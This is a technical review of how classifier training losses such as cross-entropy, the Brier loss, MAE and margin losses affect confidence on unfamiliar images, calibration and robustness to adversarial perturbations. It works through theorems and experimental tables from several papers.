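Cross-entropy is at most part of the cause. Networks of a common design become almost certain about inputs far enough from their training data, whichever loss they were trained with. For ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things, the loss does seem to affect how well a network's confidence separates them from familiar ones. When Zhan and colleagues compared the five standard losses on photographs of house numbers, the three bounded ones did better than cross-entropy. But an unbounded loss also did better in the same experiment, as did another in a separate study.

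### The level of confidence and the ranking

A network can be far too confident on unfamiliar inputs and still be good at detecting them. Suppose a network gives three familiar photographs confidences of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and three unfamiliar ones 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. Every familiar photograph ranks above every unfamiliar one, so AUROC is 100%, and a threshold of 0.95 separates the two groups. Yet 0.92 is far too high as a probability that the network's answer is correct, because the right answer isn't among its classes.

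A second network gives confidences of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 for the familiar photographs and 0.35, 0.42 and 0.45 for the unfamiliar ones. Its confidence is fairly low on every unfamiliar photograph, but the familiar photograph has the higher confidence in only four of the nine pairs. Its AUROC is therefore 44%, slightly worse than guessing.

Real networks show the same split. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured both quantities for networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. SVHN is the collection of house numbers. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

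| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence, familiar | Average confidence, unfamiliar | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 93.8% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.80 | 85.0% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.57 | 71.0% | 87% |

The network trained on CIFAR-100 has the lowest confidence on unfamiliar images, but it also has the worst ranking because it isn't very confident about familiar images either. The last column shows that a fairly high AUROC can be misleading. With an AUROC of 85%, a system set to keep 95% of its familiar inputs would also accept more than three quarters of the house numbers.

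Temperature scaling can lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it leaves AUROC unchanged when there are two classes and is not guaranteed to improve it when there are more.

### Why confidence approaches 1 far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved a theorem about inputs very far from the training data. For almost any input x, if all its numbers are multiplied by a factor α, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as α grows. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU or leaky ReLU units, with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

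The proof has four steps.

1. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its input unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant for each logit. The units therefore divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logit of class k is vₖ · x + aₖ, where vₖ is a list of weights and aₖ is a constant.
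2. The inputs αx form a straight line outwards from the origin. Each region is convex, so once the line has left a region it can't come back. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the line stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. The class with the largest vₖ · x eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
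4. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose the logits for dog, cat and horse in the last region are 0.3α, 0.1α and 0. The confidence in "dog" rises from 0.39 at α = 1 to 0.84 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50, although the input has not become any more like a dog.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest vₖ · x. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which they consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Ties are then possible only for a negligible set of directions, so the theorem holds for "almost any" input.

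A bounded loss alone can't remove this kind of overconfidence, because the proof doesn't depend on the training loss. The theorem holds for a network trained with MAE or the Brier loss, and also for an untrained network with random weights. A different loss can change only how far out the effect begins. If it halved all the slopes in the example, the confidence would reach 0.84 at α = 20 instead of α = 10. Temperature scaling has the same effect, since dividing the logits by T means the input must be roughly T times as far away to reach the same confidence.

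### Architectures that behave differently

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. The bump for training example xᵢ has a value at each input proportional to e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to xᵢ and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero and so are the logits, so softmax gives each class about the same probability.

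They also worked out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the bump heights of any two classes. With K classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

(1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough to put every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Hein and colleagues state the result for a network trained with cross-entropy. Networks trained with this loss can therefore give near-certain or nearly uniform predictions far from the data, depending on their architecture.

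Capping a ReLU network's logits also means that the theorem no longer applies, because the top class's lead can't grow without limit. But a cap doesn't guarantee low confidence. Suppose a network has ten classes and passes each logit through a smooth increasing function that levels off at −3 and 3. Far from the data, every logit that grows with α ends up at 3 and every logit that falls ends up at −3. If five logits grow and five fall, the top five tie and the confidence approaches 0.20. If one grows and nine fall, the confidence approaches 0.98. The number that grow depends on the direction.

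### From the theorem to real images

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and can't be scaled up indefinitely. They tested the construction by scaling up random noise and finding the smallest factor α that produced 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on the MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

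They then changed the training data and kept cross-entropy. Half of each batch was ordinary training images. The other half was noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. On the noise, a second term in the loss penalised the network's highest log probability. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to maximise the network's confidence, then applied the penalty. The next table gives average confidence and AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Altered noise" means noise they altered in the same way at test time.

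| Test images | Cross-entropy alone | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.80, 85.0% | 0.33, 97.8% | 0.26, 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76, 85.6% | 0.76, 85.0% | 0.76, 85.2% |
| Noise | 0.83, 82.7% | 0.10, 100% | 0.10, 100% |
| Altered noise | 1.00, 3.5% | 0.99, 3.2% | 0.11, 99.9% |

Training on noise greatly reduced the network's confidence on house numbers, which it had never seen, without reducing its accuracy. The test error was 8.9% with cross-entropy alone and 8.4% with altered noise. The training made no difference to confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like those in CIFAR-10. It also did not eliminate the effect in the theorem. The median α for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but the network still became almost certain when the noise was scaled far enough.

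These results are evidence against the idea that cross-entropy inevitably causes high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so neither cross-entropy nor the alternative losses directly penalise confidence on them. The network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is a side effect of how it learned the familiar ones. The loss could still influence that behaviour, but only experiments can show how much.

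### Five losses on house numbers

The photographs of house numbers in SVHN aren't far from CIFAR-10 in the theorem's sense, because their pixel values have the same range. Zhan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the five standard losses and with their own GenCE, and measured how well the networks separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN and from CIFAR-100. Their main score was the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ rᵢ log rᵢ, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

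| Loss | Maximum | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCE | none | 94.87 ± 1.33 | 87.22 ± 0.11 |
| Brier loss | 2 | 93.84 ± 0.50 | 86.79 ± 0.17 |
| MAE | 2 | 91.61 ± 1.00 | 86.18 ± 0.20 |
| GCE | 1/q | 90.41 ± 2.09 | 86.60 ± 0.62 |
| Cross-entropy | none | 88.40 ± 3.43 | 86.24 ± 0.47 |
| Focal loss | none | 87.57 ± 3.20 | 86.36 ± 0.62 |

Among the five standard losses, the three bounded ones are best at separating SVHN images from familiar ones. With the Brier loss, an SVHN image gets higher confidence than a familiar one in 6% of pairs, compared with 12% for cross-entropy. This is better evidence for bounded losses than anything in the calibration results. Properness doesn't explain the order, since MAE and GCE are improper but beat cross-entropy, which is proper. The speed at which the losses raise confidence doesn't explain it either, since focal loss is the slowest and comes last.

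The Brier loss leads cross-entropy by 5.4 points, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, so that gap is probably not due to chance. MAE's lead is only twice its standard error and GCE's about 1.1 times, which is weak evidence with five runs each. Cross-entropy's low average may also come more from occasional runs in which the network gave house numbers very confident labels than from a steady disadvantage. That would still be a problem for an engineer who trains only one network.

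On CIFAR-100, the five standard losses are within 0.6 points of one another. Any advantage that a bounded loss has on SVHN nearly disappears when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. Using the highest probability as the score instead of entropy lowers each figure by at most 0.6 points and doesn't change the order of the losses on SVHN.

The losses also rank differently on SVHN than on calibration. Focal loss had the lowest ECE of the five on CIFAR-10 but the lowest AUROC on SVHN, while MAE and GCE had the highest ECE but a higher AUROC than cross-entropy. One possible reason is that focal loss also lowers confidence on familiar images, which brings them closer to the unfamiliar ones. But the Brier loss also slows the growth of confidence, and it had the highest AUROC of the five, so this can't be the full explanation. Choosing a loss for its low ECE may therefore produce a worse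 detector of unfamiliar inputs.

GenCE complicates the case for bounded losses because it is unbounded and came first on both datasets. Zhan and colleagues credit its division by the batch total, arguing that a confident answer must stand out from the rest of the batch, which is hard when all the inputs are unfamiliar. But this division happens only in training, when every image in the batch is familiar. At test time they used the ordinary softmax probabilities, so their explanation holds only if the effect of training carries over to unfamiliar images.

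Results differ as much between studies as between losses. With cross-entropy, the network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85.0% on house numbers, against 88.4% here. Training on altered noise as well raised it to 98.1%, above every loss in the table. The two experiments used different training settings, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training a network on inputs outside its classes may help more than changing the loss.

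### The high error margin loss

Spratling and Schütt also argue that cross-entropy can overwrite what the network has learned about other examples, because it never stops rewarding higher confidence. They suspect that this harms performance on rare classes and, when a network learns several tasks in turn, on the earlier tasks. With their alternative, the high error margin loss, an example stops changing the weights once its correct class is far enough ahead.

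For each wrong class i, the error is

eᵢ = max(0, logit of class i − logit of the correct class + μ),

where μ is the required lead. The error of the correct class is zero. Spratling and Schütt set μ to √(2000/n), where n is the number of training images, which gives 0.2 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

Spratling and Schütt attribute the low accuracy of older margin losses to averaging these errors over all classes and all images, which makes the loss tiny while some images are still misclassified. Suppose a network has ten classes and one image has errors of 1.0 for "cat", 0.1 for "horse" and zero for the rest. The average is 0.11, and if the other 99 images in the batch have no errors, the batch average is only 0.0011. The high error margin loss drops every error below the image's own average and takes the mean of the rest, which here leaves only the 1.0 for "cat". It then averages only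 over images with a loss above zero, so the 99 images without errors don't dilute the mistake and the batch loss is also 1.0.

The next table compares this loss with cross-entropy and LogitNorm, which computes cross-entropy on logits rescaled to a fixed length. The values are calculated for a photograph of a dog, with μ = 0.2 and τ = 0.04 for LogitNorm.

| Logits for dog, cat, horse | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | High error margin |
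|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.41 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| 10, 20, 0 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

In the second row, the network is comfortably right, yet cross-entropy can still fall a lot if the logits grow. The other two losses can fall little or no further. The last two rows show that the high error margin loss is unbounded. Multiplying wrong logits by ten raises it from 1.2 to 10.2 and has a similar effect on cross-entropy. LogitNorm stays at 11.2, and at this τ it cannot exceed about 35.4.

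The high error margin loss doesn't reward truthful probabilities either. With two classes, its value on one image is max(0, 0.2 − m), where m is the margin. The expected loss is lowest when "dog" leads by 0.2, whether the true probability of "dog" is 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. With ten classes, an image on which the correct class leads all the others by exactly 0.2 has a loss of zero but a softmax confidence of only 0.12. The confidences of such a network may still rank inputs well, but they are not reliable as probabilities.

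Spratling and Schütt compared the losses on five image datasets with three networks each, usually training every network five times. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the high error margin loss gave a better AUROC for unknown classes than cross-entropy in 14 of the 15 cases. It also had the best average of all the losses they tried, ahead of LogitNorm. Cross-entropy was only about one percentage point more accurate on ordinary test images. They also tested one bounded loss that works directly on the softmax probabilities, the Dice loss, which measures the overlap between predictions and labels and always lies between 0 and 1. It was worse than the high error margin loss at detecting unknown classes, but it was also far less accurate on ordinary images, which makes the result harder to interpret.

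Networks trained with an unbounded loss can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs better than those trained with cross-entropy, so the improvement doesn't require a bound. Spratling and Schütt attribute it to the margin, which stops training from raising confidence further. That fits their results and LogitNorm's, but restraining confidence isn't enough by itself. Focal loss restrains confidence more than any other standard loss and came last on house numbers, and the plain penalty on logit length that Wei and colleagues tried made detection worse. A loss that stops raising confidence at a margin may differ in an important way from one that only slows the increase. Training with the high error margin loss and the Brier loss in the same experiment would help to settle this.

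### Calibration when the inputs change

A network that is perfectly calibrated on its training distribution can become miscalibrated when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a network reports a confidence of 0.9 for every photograph and is right on 95% of sharp ones and 70% of blurred ones. If 80% of the photographs are sharp, its accuracy is 90% and it is perfectly calibrated. If fog leaves only 20% of them sharp, accuracy falls to 75% and ECE rises from zero to 15%.

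The network would have avoided this by reporting 0.95 for sharp photographs and 0.70 for blurred ones. Strictly proper losses reward that distinction. With two classes, separating the two kinds of photograph lowers the expected cross-entropy on the original mix from 0.325 to 0.281, and the expected Brier loss from 0.18 to 0.16. Expected MAE is lowest when the network reports 1 for both kinds, so it gives no incentive to distinguish them. The incentive depends on whether the loss is strictly proper, not on whether it is bounded. Neither property helps with a kind of damage that was absent from the training data.

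When an input belongs to none of the classes, every answer is wrong, so any confidence is overconfidence. The figures of Hein and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how such inputs affect calibration. Their network trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy alone was 91.1% accurate with an average confidence of 94.9%, so it was overconfident by about four points. If a tenth of its inputs were house numbers, its average confidence would be 93.4% and its accuracy 82.0%, so its ECE would be at least 11%. For the network trained with altered noise, the same mix gives a gap between average confidence and accuracy of under six points. The level of confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore affects calibration directly, whatever the AUROC.

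Corrupted images, such as photographs with added noise or blur, lie between these cases because they still have a correct answer. In Spratling and Schütt's experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy, LogitNorm and the high error margin loss were all about 75% accurate on clean images and slightly under 50% on corrupted ones, averaged over the five datasets, with a small advantage for cross-entropy. These figures don't measure calibration, but they imply that average confidence would have to fall by more than 25 points to match the drop in accuracy. By comparison, the largest difference in ECE between cross-entropy and the Brier loss on clean images was about 16 points. A temperature fitted on clean images can't be relied on to lower confidence by the amount needed.

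## Does cross-entropy make networks easier to fool with adversarial inputs?

Cross-entropy may make networks slightly easier to fool, but the choice of loss matters much less than training on adversarial inputs. Without such training, networks withstand some attacks much better if engineers cap the logits or replace cross-entropy with the square loss, but stronger attacks remove most of that advantage. Among networks trained on adversarial inputs, the square loss has kept a lead of about three percentage points over cross-entropy. The square loss on raw outputs has no maximum, so a bound on the loss can't explain the lead.

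Researchers measure robustness as accuracy on test images that an attack has altered. The strength of an attack is the largest change it may make to any pixel, so a strength of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels and changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It then reduces any total change that exceeds the limit to the limit and repeats these steps, often 100 times. Adversarial training runs such an attack on every batch of training images and trains the network on the altered images.

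### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier is hard to fool if its decision boundary lies far from the inputs it classifies. One criticism of cross-entropy is that it produces boundaries much closer to the data than necessary.

Take a linear classifier and two training examples, each with two measurements. The first measurement is 9 for class A and 11 for class B, and the second is 1 for both. The safest boundary is where the first measurement equals 10, at a distance of 1 from each example. Gradient descent finds a different one. It treats the classifier's constant term as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, and each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. The second measurement is also always 1, so if all the weights start at zero, its weight and the constant term stay equal. For the score to be zero halfway between the examples, each must supply half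 of −10, which makes the score proportional to

x₁ − 5x₂ − 5.

This boundary lies only 1/√(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.20 from each example. An attacker can move the class B example to the boundary by changing it from (11, 1) to about (10.96, 1.19). Most of that change is in the measurement that carried no information about the class.

The argument relies only on each gradient step adding multiples of the training inputs to the weights. This also happens with MAE, the Brier loss and the square loss, so the problem isn't specific to cross-entropy. Subtracting the average from each measurement before training restores the full distance of 1. The last layer of a deep network may still have the problem, because its inputs often come from ReLU units and so don't average zero.

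### Large logits and scattered features

*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* proves that the best logits under cross-entropy are infinite. When the loss is at its minimum, every entry of its gradient with respect to the logits is zero. The entry for a wrong class is that class's softmax probability, which is proportional to e raised to its logit, and this can be zero only if the logit is minus infinity. The best logits therefore have no Lipschitz constant, so an arbitrarily small change to an image could change them by any amount.

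The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the network is vulnerable, because the gaps between the logits are infinite too. The same problem arises with finite logits. If the margin on an image is m and changes by at most L per unit of change in the image, no alteration smaller than m/L can change the prediction. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, which leaves m/L unchanged. Large logits therefore make a network easier to fool only if L grows faster than m. Switching to MAE, the Brier loss or GCE wouldn't help, because infinite logits minimize those losses too.

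Another possible explanation involves the features from which the last layer computes the logits. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't fix where the features of each class should lie. If the features are thinly scattered, a small change to an image might move its features into a region where the network has seen few examples. Hu and colleagues cite work by Tianyu Pang and others that links cross-entropy to adversarial weakness and proposes a loss based on matching in feature space. But they also cite a proof that the features collapse into a regular arrangement anyway once cross-entropy becomes small enough.

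### A bounded function before the softmax

*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* compares several ways of keeping logits small while training with cross-entropy. Logit squeezing adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the logit vector. The logits that minimise the loss are then finite. They equal (1 − p)/λ for the correct class, where p is its softmax probability, and −r/λ for a wrong class with softmax probability r. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 3.1 and a confidence of 0.72.

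Another option is to pass each raw score z through a bounded function and use the result, multiplied by a constant c, as the logit. The obvious choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which approaches −1 and 1 without reaching them. Cross-entropy therefore keeps falling as the scores grow toward infinity, even though the logits stay small. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with small logits were still easy to fool if their scores before the tanh were large.

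The paper proposes a function that reaches its highest and lowest values at finite scores. It is

g(z) = tanh(z/2) + 2z × s(1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This function rises to 1.20 at z = 2.40 and then falls back towards 1. For negative scores, it drops to −1.20 at z = −2.40 and then rises back towards −1. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the score is 2.40 for the correct class and −2.40 for the others. Trained networks came close to this, with the largest absolute score averaging about 2.4 whatever the value of c.

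The cap on the logits limits confidence to 0.66 with ten classes and c = 1.2, the largest value tried on CIFAR-10. Yet one of these networks classified 94.6% of the test images correctly, so its probabilities would need rescaling before anyone relied on them. If training also adjusts c, minimising cross-entropy increases it and the gain in robustness disappears.

### How robustness can be false

An attack can fail because no small alteration changes the prediction, or because the attack didn't find one that does. Suppose a network's margin on a photograph is 1, and changing every pixel by 0.01 would bring it to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 200 doesn't move the decision boundary, but it lowers the probability of the wrong class to about e^(−200), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero as well, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network appears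 robust. Dividing the logits by 200 before the attack makes the gradient usable again.

The flat part of a bounded loss near p = 0 can't protect a network in this way, because an attack that gets there has already succeeded. Attacks start from correctly classified images, so the slope near p = 1 matters instead, and cross-entropy is nearly flat there too. A small slope alone does little to hinder an attack, since the usual form of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Attacks can fail when rounding errors swamp the gradient, or when following it raises the loss without leading to a wrong answer. An attacker can also maximise a different loss from the one used in training.

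The next table shows how the apparent gains change under stronger attacks, giving accuracy in per cent for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at strength 8/255. The Square Attack tries random changes and uses no gradients. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and is run here with five restarts. Its targeted version steers the image towards a particular wrong class and uses a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when all the logits are rescaled.

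| Training | Attack | Cross-entropy alone | Logit squeezing | Label smoothing | Bounded function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Square Attack | 0.3 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
| Normal | AutoPGD | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Normal | Targeted AutoPGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | Square Attack | 54.5 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| Adversarial | AutoPGD | 48.6 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Adversarial | Targeted AutoPGD | 46.1 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 46.2 |

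The paper argues from the Square Attack results that small logits do more than hide gradients, and it is right, because hidden gradients can't stop a random search. But the targeted attack fooled the normally trained networks on practically every image at the same strength, whichever method limited the logits. The images that survived the Square Attack therefore had adversarial versions at that strength, but 5,000 random tries didn't find them. Limiting the logits made these versions harder to find but didn't move the decision boundary far enough from the images to eliminate them. This could still help against an attacker who can only query the network.

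Results on MNIST were more favourable to the bounded function. With normal training and an attack strength of 0.15, it raised one network's accuracy under AutoPGD from 31.6% to 75.8%. Under the targeted attack, it raised accuracy from 27.7% to 38.6%, about a quarter of the gain under AutoPGD.

Adversarial training improved robustness far more than any limit on the logits. With cross-entropy alone, it raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the targeted attack from 0% to 46.1%. Adding the bounded function raised accuracy by only 0.1 points more, and in a larger network lowered it by 0.6 points. The highest accuracies under this attack, 49.9% and 53.8% for the two networks, came from TRADES, which keeps cross-entropy and adds a penalty for differences between the predictions on clean and altered images. Each figure comes from one training run with the best setting for that attack, so differences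 of about a point may be due to chance.

A flatter loss can leave robustness unchanged. Random noise of up to 16/255 changed the adversarially trained network's loss by an average of 0.269 with cross-entropy alone and 0.0068 with the bounded function. The average operator norm of the convolution layers, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change, fell from 17.1 to 4.4. Yet the two networks were almost equally accurate under the targeted attack. The bounded function presumably reduced both the margin m and its rate of change L, leaving m/L about the same.

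### The square loss under stronger attacks

Hu and colleagues also tested robustness in the study that found the square loss lowers ECE, using PGD and AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines two versions of AutoPGD with the Square Attack and FAB. The table gives accuracy in per cent for normally trained networks, averaged over five runs, with both attacks at strength 2/255.

| Dataset and network | Loss | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
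|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.15 | 8.81 | 2.74 |
| | Square loss | 95.04 | 30.53 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.94 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| | Square loss | 95.02 | 37.47 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 79.82 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| | Square loss | 78.91 | 13.76 | 3.67 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 77.89 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| | Square loss | 79.65 | 6.48 | 2.73 |

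With ResNet-18, the square loss leads by 21.7 points under PGD but by 1.4 points under AutoAttack. With the wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the lead falls from 36.4 points to 5.0. The square loss still leads in all four AutoAttack comparisons, so the advantage is probably real. However, every network misclassifies at least 94% of the altered images, and all of them score zero at a perturbation size of 8/255.

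PGD has particular difficulty with the square loss because a larger loss doesn't always mean a worse prediction. Suppose the network's output for a photograph of a dog exactly equals its target, the simplex code for "dog". The attacker can increase the square loss by doubling the output, but the network still predicts "dog", with a "probability" of 1.9 for that class and −0.1 for each of the other nine.

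Hu and colleagues therefore tried other objectives for the attack. One was the angle between the output and the code of the correct class, which doesn't change when the output is doubled. Applying softmax to the estimated probabilities and then maximising cross-entropy worked better in most cases, and the PGD figures in the table come from this version. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed PGD attack might lower the accuracy of the square-loss networks further.

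The adversarial-training experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of PGD steps per batch. The AutoAttack figures are for a perturbation strength of 8/255.

| Loss | PGD steps in training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3 | 86.87 | 37.08 |
| Square loss | 3 | 87.31 | 40.46 |
| Cross-entropy | 7 | 84.50 | 41.88 |
| Square loss | 7 | 84.52 | 44.76 |

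The square loss gains 3.4 points with three steps and 2.9 with seven, without lowering ordinary accuracy. This is the best experimental evidence here against cross-entropy, because the gain appears under strong attacks on networks with substantial robustness. But the square-loss networks also trained on images from a different attack, the angle attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Using seven steps instead of three improved cross-entropy by 4.8 points, more than changing the loss did.

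Hu and colleagues also proved that the square loss keeps the boundary away from the data in very wide networks with one hidden layer, when the two classes are separated by a gap. With high probability, the distance from the boundary to the nearest possible input is at least some constant C, which doesn't shrink as the training set grows. The theorem gives no value for C, so we can't use it to predict whether a network will withstand a particular attack. It also doesn't show that cross-entropy does worse.

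### Which losses lead to low adversarial error?

Theory can compare losses without relying on any particular attack. A classifier's adversarial error is the share of inputs that it misclassifies after the worst alteration of size up to ε. This error is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises another loss, called a surrogate. A surrogate is calibrated for adversarial error, in a sense unrelated to ECE, if bringing its expected value close to the minimum on any given input also brings the adversarial error on that input close to its minimum.

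Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved in *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex loss is calibrated in this sense for two-class linear classifiers. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so the size of the score equals the distance from the input to the boundary. A prediction counts as correct only if the input lies on the right side by more than ε.

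The proof considers an input that belongs to either class with probability 0.5. If the input is more than ε from the boundary, the adversarial error is 50%, because the prediction is right for one of the two labels. If it is within ε of the boundary, an attacker can make the prediction wrong whichever label is correct, so the error is 100%. A good surrogate must therefore have a higher expected value near the boundary than further away. For a convex loss, the average over the two labels is convex and takes the same value at scores of m and −m, so it is lowest at m = 0, where the boundary passes through the input.

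Bounded losses are never convex, so this theorem doesn't rule them out, but the standard ones fail the same test. A loss passes only if its average is lower at a safe distance from the boundary than near it. The table shows the results for the losses compared in this report, using the score as the margin.

| Loss | Maximum | Average at m = 0 | Average at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.69 | 0.81 |
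| Focal loss, γ = 2 | none | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Brier loss | 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| MAE | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MAE, shifted by 1 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.38 |

Cross-entropy and the Brier loss fail because they are strictly proper, which means they reward truthful probabilities. When two classes are equally likely, the truthful probability is 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of zero, so rewarding it conflicts with keeping the decision boundary away from ambiguous inputs. MAE with two classes is twice the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. It fails because its values for the two labels always add up to the same constant, the property that also protects it from uniform label noise. When the classes are equally likely, its average is therefore the same at every margin, and minimizing it does not keep the boundary away from the input.

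Shifting a bounded loss can correct this. The shifted loss uses m − β in place of m, so m must be larger by β to give the same loss. Bao and colleagues show that the sigmoid loss passes for every positive β. The ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side, passes when β is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A squared loss clipped to values between 0 and 1 passes for any β from 0 to ε, so it doesn't need a shift.

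In *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021) extended the result on convex losses to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and to the set of all possible classifiers. They also proved that, with linear classifiers, convex losses fail even when computed on the worst alteration of each input, as in adversarial training. For a decreasing loss, the worst alteration moves the input by ε towards the wrong side, which is equivalent to a shift of β = ε. The average loss over the two labels is still convex and symmetric after the shift, so its lowest point is still at m = 0.

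By the same reasoning, MAE has a theoretical advantage over cross-entropy. Adversarial training of a linear classifier with MAE minimises a sigmoid loss shifted by ε, and this shifted loss passes the test. The Brier loss doesn't have this advantage when ε is small. MAE could still do worse in practice. Adversarial training relies on images that the network gets wrong, and MAE is almost flat on confident mistakes, so the network might learn little from them. The experiments above didn't include MAE, GCE or the Brier loss, so they don't show which effect is larger.

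### How much the theory says about cross-entropy

The case against convex losses depends on inputs whose two classes are almost equally likely. If the true probability of one class is η, the score that minimises cross-entropy is log(η/(1 − η)), provided the input allows a score that large. The input is safe from perturbations of size ε if the score's magnitude is larger than ε. For ε = 0.1, only inputs with η between 0.475 and 0.525 fail this condition. Bao and colleagues prove that cross-entropy is calibrated for linear classifiers if the data contain no inputs in that range. They also show that the hinge loss, a convex loss that falls in a straight line to zero, is calibrated if the data contain no inputs with η close to 0.5. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 have a clear label, so the theorem against convex losses probably explains little of why image classifiers are easy to fool.

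Minimising a calibrated loss doesn't always minimise adversarial error over all the data. The calibration test looks at each input separately, but a linear classifier can't choose the best score for every input independently. Bao and colleagues originally claimed that calibration was enough, then withdrew the claim in a corrected paper and credited Awasthi and colleagues with a counterexample. For linear classifiers, calibration is enough if some classifier in the set has zero adversarial error. But convex losses also lead to the lowest adversarial error under that condition, so the shifted bounded losses no longer have an advantage.

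Bao and colleagues' simulations give mixed support to bounded losses. On artificial data with flipped labels near the boundary, the shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of the examples vulnerable to attack, compared with 10.4% for the shifted hinge loss. For linear classifiers trained on nine other two-class tasks, with ε = 0.1, the adversarial error averaged 10.3% with the ramp loss, 11.4% with the hinge loss, 13.0% with the sigmoid loss and 28.6% with cross-entropy. The unbounded hinge loss did better on average than the bounded sigmoid loss, so a bound alone doesn't explain the ranking. Cross-entropy's poor result may be partly due to the fixed length of the weights, which prevents the confident predictions it would normally reach.

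### Limits that no classifier can beat

Some adversarial weakness comes from the data and would remain under any loss. Suppose a photograph of a dog and one of a cat are equally common and less than 2ε apart. An attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them. If a classifier gives "dog" a probability r for that image, its expected cross-entropy under attack is at least −0.5 log r − 0.5 log(1 − r), which is never below 0.69. The minimum is 0.5 for the Brier loss and 1 for MAE. The three losses are on different scales, so a higher minimum doesn't mean a less robust classifier.

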